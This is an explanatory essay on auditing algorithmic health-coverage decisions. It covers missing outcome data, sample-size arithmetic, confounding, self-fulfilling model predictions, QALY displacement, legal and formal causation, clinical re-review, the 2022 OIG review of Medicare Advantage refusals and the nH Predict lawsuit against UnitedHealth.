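A model that predicts the risk of death correctly will seem to exaggerate it if the data omit some deaths, as *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* points out. In *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues (2024) found that a Californian health system had missed 19 percent of the deaths among its seriously ill patients and was more likely to miss them in socially vulnerable areas. An auditor who relied on those records might wrongly conclude that a model overstates the needs of people in poor areas.

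### Who drops out

If an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, there may be no claim whether the patient goes without it or pays privately, so the two cases can look the same in the insurer's files. People who change insurer disappear from the old insurer's data on the day they leave. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by excluding anyone with less than a full year of Medicare enrolment, and they left out private Medicare plans' claims because these were often incomplete. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of data quality, but an audit of a private plan couldn't leave out that plan's claims.

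People who die while waiting may be recorded under a misleading label. The AIHW's *Aged care assessment cessation reason code N[N]* (2023) lists the standard reasons for ending an aged care assessment in Australia, including "lost contact with person" and "consent/application withdrawn", but not death. The assessor portal may still record deaths, because the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 3* (2025) gives "Client deceased" as a reason for rejecting a referral. An auditor should therefore ask for the portal data as well as the standard codes. Many people could be affected. CathNews reports that 4,812 older Australians died in the 2024–25 financial year while waiting for care that assessors had found they needed. Reviews of funding decisions have a similar gap. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that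 applicants had withdrawn 215 of the 606 reviews that the department had finalised by June 2026, but gives no reasons.

England's waiting list data have related problems. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that a patient who dies before treatment counts as a "completed" pathway, the same category as patients treated as outpatients. Another 14 percent of removals since 2021 have been "unreported", meaning the list shrank by more than the reported figures explain. Most of these removals are probably routine. NHS England linked the 2025 cases to hospital data and found that at least 73 percent had some hospital activity before or after the removal. But the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annex Waiting Lists and Unreported Removals* (2026) lists data that are still unavailable, including the reason for each removal and what happened to the patient afterwards.

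Researchers often respond to such gaps by excluding the patients concerned. *Opioid prescribing to people on orthopaedic waiting lists during the covid-19 pandemic* excluded everyone whose wait didn't end in a hospital admission, because the data couldn't reliably separate people who had died from people who had declined treatment. An audit of a waiting list can't exclude these patients, because deaths among them may be the harm it is meant to detect.

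Transplant medicine has a better way to track why patients leave a waiting list. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT) Consensus Statement on Outcome Measures* recommends recording whether each patient left because of death, deterioration, improvement or a transplant, and analysing these as competing risks, meaning events that can prevent one another. *Effect of Pediatric Heart Transplant Waitlist Inactivation on Waitlist and Posttransplant Outcomes* counts death and removal for deterioration as one outcome, which occurred in 628 of 5,202 children. With this combined count, a hospital can't improve its figures by removing patients from the list shortly before they die.

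When some outcomes are unknown, the auditor can calculate how much they could change the result. *Enhancing tertiary cardiology triage with vectorcardiographic features*, a study of an AI triage model in São Paulo, had one-year outcomes for 274 of 303 patients. The researchers tested their results assuming first that none of the missing patients had the outcome, then that all of them did. Because nearly 10 percent of patients were missing, the two assumptions give event rates nearly 10 percentage points apart. That range is far too wide for an audit that needs to detect a difference of 1 point.

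### People who got no money

The auditor needs the same outcome data on patients the system refused as on those it funded. These data are often missing because of selective labels, meaning that the decision about a patient determines whether the outcome is observed. The same problem affects predictive models. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examined predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support, nobody can know whether the patient would otherwise have recovered. Ten ways of handling these unknown outcomes produced models that performed similarly on the known cases but gave fundamentally different predictions for the unknown ones. An auditor who tested only the known cases would have had little reason to prefer any of the ten.

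The auditor also needs data on people who never reached the system. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* reports that many US home care agencies turn away patients whose private Medicare plans impose burdensome paperwork. If no agency makes a request for such a patient, the plan's log may contain no refusal, so a plan whose process deters many requests could have a low refusal rate. Working back from serious events finds only some of these people, so the auditor can also list everyone who was eligible, such as all members discharged after a hip replacement, and check who has no decision on file.

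### Health before and after

People with large care budgets are usually frailer than people with small ones, so they will probably do worse even if the money helps them. The auditor therefore needs a baseline measure of each person's health from before the decision. Past medical records are a convenient source, but they can make people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. In Jeong and colleagues' study, among participants with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 99 percent of those whose blood sugar had been tested in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39 percent of the rest. Part of that gap exists because doctors keep testing people after a diagnosis. A short health check for every applicant would avoid the problem.

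Patients are usually the best source of data on their pain and daily functioning. Patient-reported outcomes are their answers to standard questions, such as how bad the pain is from 0 to 10, and the auditor should ask the same questions before and after the decision. The main weakness of these data is that many patients may not respond. In *Addressing the surgical waiting list through comprehensive geriatric assessment*, 38 percent of 256 older people waiting for gallbladder surgery answered a survey, and staff couldn't reach about a quarter of the patients after five phone calls. If the sickest people don't answer, the average outcome will look better than it is.

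Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) combine length and quality of life in one number. Each year is weighted from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health), though some scales give negative weights to states people consider worse than death. Two years at 0.6 equal 1.2 QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys that ask the public to compare states of health. Because the unit is the same for every treatment, an auditor can use it to measure displacement. If the same money could gain one patient 0.3 QALYs or three other patients 0.2 each, the second use would produce twice as much health.

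QALYs are controversial, partly because extending the life of someone with a lasting disability can count for less than extending the life of someone without one. US law forbids Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. QALYs can also miss benefits of home care. EQ-5D, a common questionnaire for calculating them, measures mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, but not loneliness or dignity. An auditor could report QALYs alongside the separate outcomes, so that readers who reject the QALY weights can still use the results.

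### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose that 10 percent of patients return to hospital within 30 days, and an auditor wants to know whether a new system reduces this to 9 percent. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which is called the power of the study. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of patients needed in each group is then:

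(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ (0.10 − 0.09)² ≈ 13,500

The audit needs about 27,000 patients in total. With 500 in each group, the auditor would have about an 8 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Rarer outcomes require even more patients. To detect a rise in deaths from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the auditor would need about 43,000 patients in each group, even though that rise would mean 86 more deaths in a programme of 43,000 patients.

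Incomplete records increase the required sample further. If the auditor's records contained only 42 percent of readmissions, as the Florida network's did for hospital stays, the rates would appear as about 4.2 and 3.8 percent, and the audit would need about 34,000 patients in each group. The audit also needs more patients if the payer introduces the software clinic by clinic, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per clinic, even a slight similarity (a correlation of 0.01) roughly doubles the required sample.

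Small subgroups are an even bigger problem when the outcome is rare. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested how well a model predicts deaths in hospital for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median group had about 45 patients and five deaths, too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

An auditor of a small programme can pool several years or sites, or choose a more common outcome, but may still be unable to rule out serious harm. If 50 of 500 patients returned to hospital under each system, the true rates could still differ by nearly 4 percentage points in either direction.

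## Why a patient's outcome is hard to attribute to the model

An auditor with complete records and a large sample can see what happened to patients. To work out how much of it a decision caused, the auditor also needs to know what would have happened under a different decision. Statisticians call the outcomes under each decision potential outcomes. For one patient, let Y(1) be 1 if she would die within a year with funding and 0 if she would survive, and define Y(0) the same way for the case without funding. The effect of funding on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if funding prevents her death within the year, 1 if it causes her death and 0 if it makes no difference. She either gets the funding or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. The auditor has to estimate the missing one from other patients.

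Suppose a learned model ranks 1,000 patients by their risk of dying, and a programme pays for extra care for the 200 at highest risk. Within a year, 48 of these 200 die (24 percent), whereas 60 (30 percent) would have died without the extra care. Among the other 800, who get no extra care, 5 percent die. The funding averts 12 deaths, but it looks harmful in the raw figures because funded patients die almost five times as often as the rest.

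### The money, the model and the staff

Extra care for 200 sick people would probably avert some deaths however the programme chose them, so the 12 deaths averted by the money don't show that the model chose well. To judge the choice, the auditor needs to compare the model with another way of choosing patients that spends the same amount. If the old rule would have averted 8 deaths, using the model averted 4 more, and a vendor that credits it with all 12 is overstating its effect.

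When staff can override the model, the auditor needs to measure the combined effect of the model and the staff. Suppose staff move 40 of the 200 places to patients whom the model ranked lower. If the 40 patients who lose their places would each have gained the average 6 percentage points in survival, and the 40 who replace them gain 1 point each, the change results in 2 more deaths (40 × 0.06 − 40 × 0.01).

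| How the programme allocates the money | Deaths among the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets any | 100 |
| Old rule | 92 |
| Model, no overrides | 88 |
| Model, staff move 40 places | 90 |

Overrides can also help. If staff took the 40 places from people who would have gained nothing and gave them to people whose risk would fall by 5 points, deaths would drop to 86. The override rate is 20 percent either way, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the staff are improving on the model. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 points for half of the imaginary patients and does nothing for the rest, and doctors follow 70 percent of the model's recommendations. If they follow 90 percent for the patients who benefit and 50 percent for the others, the share of all patients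 who have the bad outcome is 4 points lower than if they do the reverse.

Yang and colleagues distinguish whether the recommendation entered the decision, what the clinician intended, and what treatment the patient received. Health records usually contain only the treatment. If it matches the recommendation, the clinician may have chosen it without looking at the model. If it doesn't, the clinician may have overruled the model, or followed it and then found no care available. Even if a log shows that the recommendation appeared on the screen, the clinician may not have used it. The auditor therefore needs the decision log to record what the clinician intended in a separate field. If the auditor assumes that staff always follow the model and that patients receive all approved care, the resulting estimate probably won't describe any real programme.

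### Confounding by need

In the example, the death rate is 19 percentage points higher among funded patients than among unfunded ones. That gap has two parts:

24 − 5 = (24 − 30) + (30 − 5) = −6 + 25

The −6 is the effect of funding, and the 25 is the difference in sickness between the groups before anyone received money. Sickness confounds the comparison because it affects both who gets funded and who dies.

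The usual remedy is to compare funded and unfunded patients who were equally sick at the start. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If a nurse argued for a patient because he looked frail, and nobody wrote that down, the comparison is still unfair. The comparison is also harder if the programme funds everyone above a certain score and nobody below it, because no unfunded patient is then as sick as the funded ones and the auditor has to extrapolate. Overrides create a few exceptions, but staff had reasons for making them, and may have passed over some high scorers who seemed too ill to benefit.

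Confounding affects whole regions as well as patients. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) reviews research on how much health the National Health Service (NHS) gets for its money. Sicker areas receive larger budgets, so a simple comparison could suggest that spending causes deaths. The researchers instead used differences in spending that they could predict from census data on social conditions. This method is valid only if, after adjustment for need, those conditions affect deaths through spending alone. That is a demanding assumption because the census measures are related to deprivation. Better designs, such as introducing a system at randomly chosen sites, solve part of the problem by breaking the link between sickness and funding.

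### Missing outcomes and what bounds can show

Because of selective labels, the auditor sees outcomes with funding only for the 200 and outcomes without it only for the 800. If the model gives a low rank to someone who would have gained a lot, the auditor can't detect the mistake from the outcome data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital stops offering ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, a group that includes people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital's data won't show the improvement because none of them receive the treatment.

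An auditor who doesn't want to guess can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. In the example, 48 of the 200 funded patients died. Without funding, anywhere from 0 to 200 of them could in principle have died. The money may therefore have caused as many as 48 deaths or prevented as many as 152.

That range is certain but not very useful, and the auditor can narrow it by adding assumptions one at a time. If, without funding, the 200 sickest would have died at least as often as the other 800, at least 10 of them would have died anyway, so the funding caused at most 38 deaths. If extra care never kills anyone, the funding prevented between 0 and 152 deaths. To conclude that it prevented exactly 12, the auditor needs the 30 percent figure, perhaps from similar patients in the year before the programme began, and must then assume that nothing else changed between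 the two years. Reporting the range at each stage shows readers how much the result depends on assumptions. Auditors can use similar bounds when they know the right answer only for patients who appealed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Checking whether the model's predictions are still accurate after launch does not avoid these problems, because the predictions influence care, and care influences the outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) therefore argues for treating such predictions as interventions and evaluating their effects as well as their accuracy.

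The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. If the example's model labels 200 patients high-risk and 800 low-risk, its AUC is 0.72 when nobody gets funding. When the 200 high-risk patients get funding, 12 fewer of them die and the AUC falls to 0.69. A team that monitored only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model was getting worse.

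The opposite can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and now wants to give less. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats patients who gain little and refuses those who would gain most.

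In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survive. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow group still survive, but only 30 of the fast group do. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because acting on the forecast of early death made it come true more often.

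van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which changes in AUC indicate harm in a simplified setting, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good forecast, a rising AUC means harm. If it used to treat nobody and now treats only high-risk patients, as in the 1,000-patient example, a rising AUC means harm and a falling one means benefit. Under other combinations a rising AUC is good news. Real payers rarely start from all or nothing, so auditors can't apply these rules mechanically. But the results are enough to show that an auditor can't interpret the AUC without knowing who received care before. High accuracy on old data doesn't help either, because it gives no guarantee about the effect of the new policy.

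A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients with a predicted 30 percent risk of death actually die. The same paper shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after staff start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed anyone's risk and is useless for making decisions. A loss of calibration could therefore be a sign of success.

When a model's accuracy falls, developers often retrain it on recent data, which can do harm. Suppose funding cuts one group's death rate from 30 percent to 4 percent. A model retrained on those outcomes, without information on who got funding, would rate these patients as lower risk than unfunded patients, 5 percent of whom die. The funded patients could then drop in the ranking and lose the care that was keeping them alive. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that a prophecy can prevent people from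 learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death seems to confirm the prophecy, and the doctors can't tell whether treatment would have worked.

### Other changes, delay and model updates

Payers often introduce a model alongside other reforms. Kenya, for example, introduced its income model and its income-based premiums together. If fewer households keep up their cover, the cause could be errors in the model, the new premiums or both. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose the hospital opens a stroke unit the month the model starts, and the unit prevents 8 deaths. Deaths fall from 92 under the old rule to 80. Someone comparing deaths before and after would credit the model with preventing all 12 deaths, although it prevented only 4.

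The size of the effect also depends on when the auditor measures it. A one-year study can overstate the benefit if some of the 12 people whom funding saved die the following year, or understate it if this year's care prevents later deaths. Zamora and Towse describe a model in which the effect of one year's spending shrinks by a constant factor each year. If the factor is one half, the programme prevents 12 deaths in the first year, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and so on, for an eventual total of 24. The studies of NHS spending that they review count only effects within the same year.

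Suppose a trial has established that version 1 of the model leads to 88 deaths among 1,000 patients, but the payer now uses version 2, which makes a different choice for 50 of them. Even if the trial's results hold for the other 950, anywhere from none to all of those 50 patients could die. That range is too wide to show whether version 2 still leads to 4 fewer deaths than the old rule.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows such ranges with extra assumptions. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, and that staff rely more on a model that performs well for a given type of patient, which helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong. It doesn't assume that outcomes stay the same wherever two versions of a model make the same prediction,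 because staff may trust one version more. For example, doctors are likely to pay less attention to a model that flags every patient.

Trial data can disprove the assumption about correct predictions. The auditor takes the patients for whom one tested model was right and another was wrong, and checks whether they did better under the wrong one. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, particularly for a future model. So far Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the bounds only in simulations. The method also requires that the prediction doesn't affect the true answer. That is reasonable for software that diagnoses pneumonia, because the diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient has it, but not for a model that predicts death and influences who gets the care that prevents it.

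### Displacement

So far the example has counted only the 1,000 patients, but paying for their care can also affect other people. Suppose the payer funded the programme by closing a community nursing service, and the closure causes 15 deaths. Since the programme prevented 12, there is a net increase of 3 deaths. The old rule would have cost the same and led to a net increase of 7, so the model is still better by 4 deaths. An auditor could therefore correctly report both that the model improved on the old rule and that the programme did more harm than good.

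This loss to other patients is called displacement, and it is hard to measure because those patients don't appear in the programme's decision log. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement*, the health economist Daniel Howdon points out that the patients who lose out when an expensive treatment is funded are as real as those who benefit but, unlike them, usually can't be identified.

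Howdon was commenting on a study of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends drugs for the NHS in England. Committees, not a model, make these decisions, but the accounting would be the same for either. *Population-health impact of new drugs* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covered 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The researchers took the health gain and extra cost per patient from NICE's appraisals and estimated the number of patients from sales data. The drugs went to 19.8 million patients, produced 3.75 million QALYs and cost an extra £75.1 billion. The researchers assumed that the NHS could have gained one QALY for every £15,000 spent on existing services. On that assumption, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs, so the drugs caused a net loss of about 1.25 million.

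Cancer drugs accounted for 0.87 million of the lost QALYs, while drugs against infections produced a net gain. NICE approved trastuzumab for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. At a rate of £15,000 per QALY for care elsewhere, other patients lost 2.88 QALYs for each QALY the stomach cancer patients gained.

The main dispute is over whether other NHS services produce a QALY for £15,000. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY (£75.1 billion divided by 3.75 million), so the net loss disappears if other services also cost about that much per QALY. Zamora and Towse argue that several plausible sets of assumptions put the figure for other services between £20,000 and £30,000. One influential estimate was £12,936, but it would have been £18,317 without an adjustment for spending that the statistical model did not assign to any disease. The estimates also rely on death rates from only 11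 of 23 disease areas, which researchers extrapolate to the other 12 and to quality of life.

Claxton, Lomas and colleagues defend their original estimates. In *Sampson and Cookson's commentary*, they report that clinical and policy experts thought the assumptions probably understated how much health NHS spending produces. They use a later estimate of £8,000 per QALY. At that figure, £1 million spent on a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY gains about 33 QALYs and loses 125.

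Drug companies also doubt that the losses happen in practice. Writing for the industry's trade association, the ABPI, Jordan argues in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that the NHS doesn't usually cut services to pay for new drugs. Jordan adds that companies paid back £6.5 billion in rebates between 2019 and 2023. Naci and colleagues left rebates out because they were low for most of the study period. The point about cuts is weakened by the fact that displacement can also mean a service doesn't grow. For example, patients wait longer if a clinic never hires a second nurse, even though it hasn't cut anything.

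Both sides accept that displacement happens. NICE says other services have to make room for a more expensive medicine, though the effect on them varies, and ABPI's *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* also calls opportunity cost real. The study therefore gives good reason to think that new drugs displaced a large amount of health, but its conclusion that they displaced more than they produced depends on a disputed number.

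The dispute has practical consequences. In December 2025 the government announced that it would raise the range NICE normally accepts from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each additional £1 billion a year spent on new medicines would lead to the loss of about 4,500 lives and nearly 120,000 QALYs. That implies the NHS gains one QALY for roughly every £8,300 it spends elsewhere. If the figure were £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs.

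### From an average to one patient

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect doesn't show whether a refusal changed the outcome for any particular person. Suppose the programme wrongly refuses a woman as sick as the 200, and she dies. Her family asks whether the refusal killed her, but we know only that 30 percent of such patients die without funding and 24 percent die with it.

Those two death rates are compatible with very different effects on individuals. Funding might save 12 of the 200 patients and harm nobody, or it might save 60 and kill 48 others, perhaps through complications of the extra treatment. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) gives the general bounds. If *b* is the risk of death without funding and *a* is the risk with it, the share of patients whom funding would save lies between max(0, *b* − *a*) and min(*b*, 1 − *a*), which is 6 to 30 percent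 here.

Of 200 such patients without funding, 60 die, and funding would have saved between 12 and 60 of them. The probability that the refusal caused the woman's death is therefore between 20 and 100 percent. Many civil courts ask whether an act more likely than not caused the harm, and this range includes probabilities above and below 50 percent. If the auditor can assume that extra care never kills anyone, the probability is exactly 20 percent. In that case a court might reject the claims of all 60 families, even though refusals caused 12 of the deaths.

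More detailed data can narrow the range, but not always by much. Qi and Xiong study simulated patients who pass through one of three intermediate states of health, each with a 50 percent risk of a bad outcome. Switching treatment can harm no one in one simulation and a third of patients in another, even though every observable frequency is the same in both. Knowing each patient's intermediate state lowers the maximum share harmed from a half to a third. That improvement shrinks, and can disappear, if a lasting trait of the patient affects both stages of the illness.

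### The "but for" test and its alternatives

Under the usual legal test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. The test works well for a single error, but it fails when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose an insurer's software misreads a surgeon's notes and marks a request as medically unnecessary, while a clerk separately and mistakenly records that the patient's cover has lapsed. Either error alone would have blocked the payment. Removing just one would not have prevented the refusal, so under the test neither error caused it.

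Legal scholars developed the NESS test for such cases. The test counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. The misread notes and the clerk's mistake were each sufficient without the other, so the test counts both as causes.

Computer scientists use a more formal definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The auditor looks for the smallest set of events whose reversal would have prevented the outcome, and may hold some other facts fixed as they were. In the insurer's case, that set contains both errors, so each is part of the cause.

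Holding facts fixed matters when a backup would have produced the same refusal. Suppose that only the software made an error, but a budget officer would have refused the request if the software had approved it. Under the "but for" test, the software's error is again not a cause, because the request would have been refused either way. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the auditor can hold fixed the fact that the officer did not refuse the request. Reversing the software's error then leads to approval, so the error was a cause.

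Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply this definition to systems in which several AI agents and people pass instructions to one another. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter without detection. After an accident, the auditing software discards any instruction whose effect never reached the outcome, such as a second refusal issued after the patient had died. It then gives each remaining cause a degree of responsibility, calculated as 1 divided by the total number of events reversed and facts held fixed. The software and the clerk each get 1/2 for their joint errors, and the software also gets 1/2 in the backup case. These degrees aren't shares of blame and don't have to add up to 1. Failures to act count, so a reviewer who had a duty to check the refusal and didn't could also be a cause. The auditing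 software then reruns the events without each suspected cause to confirm that the outcome changes.

The method also distinguishes breaking a rule from causing harm. This is useful for insurers because a reviewer may skip a mandatory check that would not have changed the outcome. Du and Chen tested the method on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems and on reconstructed robot accidents, but not on health care. On the mathematics problems, its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third as large as those of the standard method, in which a language model reads the log and decides who was responsible.

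An auditor can rerun a decision exactly only if the software behaves identically each time and the record contains everything the participants told one another. A phone call between a reviewer and a surgeon would not be in the record. With a good enough record, an auditor could show that the insurer would have paid for the woman's care if the software had read her notes correctly. But nobody can rerun her illness, so an auditor can only estimate the probability that the care would have saved her.

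## Re-reviewing individual decisions

An auditor can ask other clinicians to make the payer's decision again from the same file. If they would have approved a request that the payer refused, the refusal was probably wrong by the standard they applied. The method works for decisions made by learned models, fixed rules or unaided staff, because the reviewers judge the decision and not how it was made. For the same reason, an auditor often can't tell from a re-review whether the software or a person made the mistake.

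### How a re-review works

The auditor draws a random sample of cases and removes anything dated after the decision from each file. A reviewer who knows that a patient fell after being refused care will find it hard to judge whether the refusal looked reasonable at the time. The auditor also hides the original result and the software's output, which is called blinding. If every case in the sample is a refusal, reviewers can guess the result, so the auditor should include some approvals. Reviewing approvals also reveals the opposite mistake, where the payer funded care that the patient didn't need.

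Reviewers need a written standard that lists the rules to apply and includes instructions for cases where the record lacks needed information. Without one, each reviewing doctor will tend to follow their own habits, and the audit will partly measure differences between reviewers.

Two reviewers then judge each file separately. Suppose two doctors re-judge 100 refusals by the physiotherapy insurer. They agree that 80 were right and 6 were wrong. They split on the other 14, with each doctor calling 7 of those wrong. They agree on 86 percent of the files, but two doctors who each picked 13 files at random to call wrong would agree on about 77 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

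(0.86 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.38 is fairly poor. The disagreement affects the insurer's error rate, which is 6 percent if both doctors must call a refusal wrong and 20 percent if one is enough.

### The 2022 review of Medicare Advantage refusals

The government pays private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, a fixed amount per member. They can therefore save money by refusing care, although they must cover what traditional Medicare covers. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General re-reviewed refusals by 15 of the largest insurers. The decisions date from the first week of June 2019, so the results are weak evidence about the software that insurers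 use today.

The investigators sampled 250 refusals of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They dropped 70 ineligible cases, such as duplicate claims and extra benefits that traditional Medicare doesn't cover.

| | Prior authorization | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Refusals they represent | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Share that met the coverage rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
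| 95 percent confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Share that met the rules and that the insurer reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

For payment refusals, the request also had to meet the insurer's own billing rules.

The investigators took fewer cases from insurers with many refusals, to spare them paperwork, so the percentages are weighted. Each prior authorization case from the two insurers with the most refusals represented about 104 refusals, and each case from the nine with the fewest represented about 21. If reviewers had found five errors in each of the three size groups, the raw error rate would have been 6.1 percent and the weighted rate 7.5 percent.

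Medical billing specialists first checked each case against the rules the insurer had cited. In 162 of the 430 cases, a doctor also judged whether the patient needed the service. One doctor could uphold a refusal, but a panel of three had to agree before the review counted a service as necessary. This probably made the estimate lower than if one doctor could have decided either way. The investigators trained the reviewers and had a second specialist check some cases, but published no agreement statistic. The review was not blind, because the sample contained only refusals and the specialists worked from the insurers' stated reasons.

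Insurers made many of the faulted prior authorization refusals by applying clinical criteria they had added to Medicare's rules. One refused a walker, estimated to cost $112, to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another required an X-ray before a CT scan, which Medicare does not generally require. The investigators couldn't say whether every such refusal broke the rules. CMS told them that insurers could add criteria that were based on evidence and didn't contradict Medicare's, but it had not explained in detail what that meant. The 13 percent is therefore the share of refused requests that traditional Medicare would probably have approved, which may be higher than the share that were refused unlawfully.

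Most of the faulted payment refusals came from staff who overlooked a document or from misconfigured claims software. In one case the software picked the wrong tax number for a physiotherapy provider, and the insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. This was an error in fixed rules, and it shows how re-reviewing one case can lead to many others.

ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports the reply of AHIP, the insurers' trade association, that the investigators had faulted just 33 of 247 refusals and that plans approved 95 percent of requests. Both points are correct. If 5 percent of requests are refused and 13 percent of those refusals are mistaken, about one request in 150 is wrongly refused. At the same weekly rate, these 15 insurers would still have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests over a year.

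AHIP has a better argument about approvals, which the review did not sample. *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, on the trade news site Becker's, reports that AHIP cited a 2018 study by the same inspector general, which estimated from a sample of cases that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for unnecessary or unreasonable stays. An audit that samples only refusals will favour generous payers, because a payer that approves everything will never wrongly refuse anyone.

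### What is known about nH Predict

The best-known dispute over software and coverage refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool belonging to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth uses it for patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one of its forecasts. The tool appears to have projected from the experience of "similar patients" that one person would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. This kind of forecast suggests a learned model, but the data, rules and source code are not public.

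In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A March order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) leaves that question for later. It records that the court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The order also entitles the plaintiffs to documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but not to the source code.

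The Senate report contains the most detailed public figures on UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. The company refused 8.7 percent of requests for care in nursing and rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. Its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

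These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. They concern requests for admission, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions. According to a company presentation from January 2022, a care coordinator "completes nH Predict" to determine the best placement, but UnitedHealthcare said the document was mistaken if it implied that the tool decided admissions. Most of the rise came in 2021 and 2022. The company told the court that it began using the tool in July 2019, while according to the Senate report, naviHealth took over these patients' care in 2021, so the timing fits the takeover better than the introduction of the tool. UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other automation at the time.

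More recent data also suggest that a high refusal rate needn't come from the tool. naviHealth refused 68 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73 percent of requests for long-term hospitals in June 2024, according to Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The company says in a sworn statement to the Minnesota court that it doesn't use nH Predict for either. naviHealth refused 14 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities, where it does use the tool.

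By late 2026, no court had decided whether the central allegation was true or whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of all affected members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose further extensions, so those dates may have moved.

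### Why the share of appeals won is not an error rate

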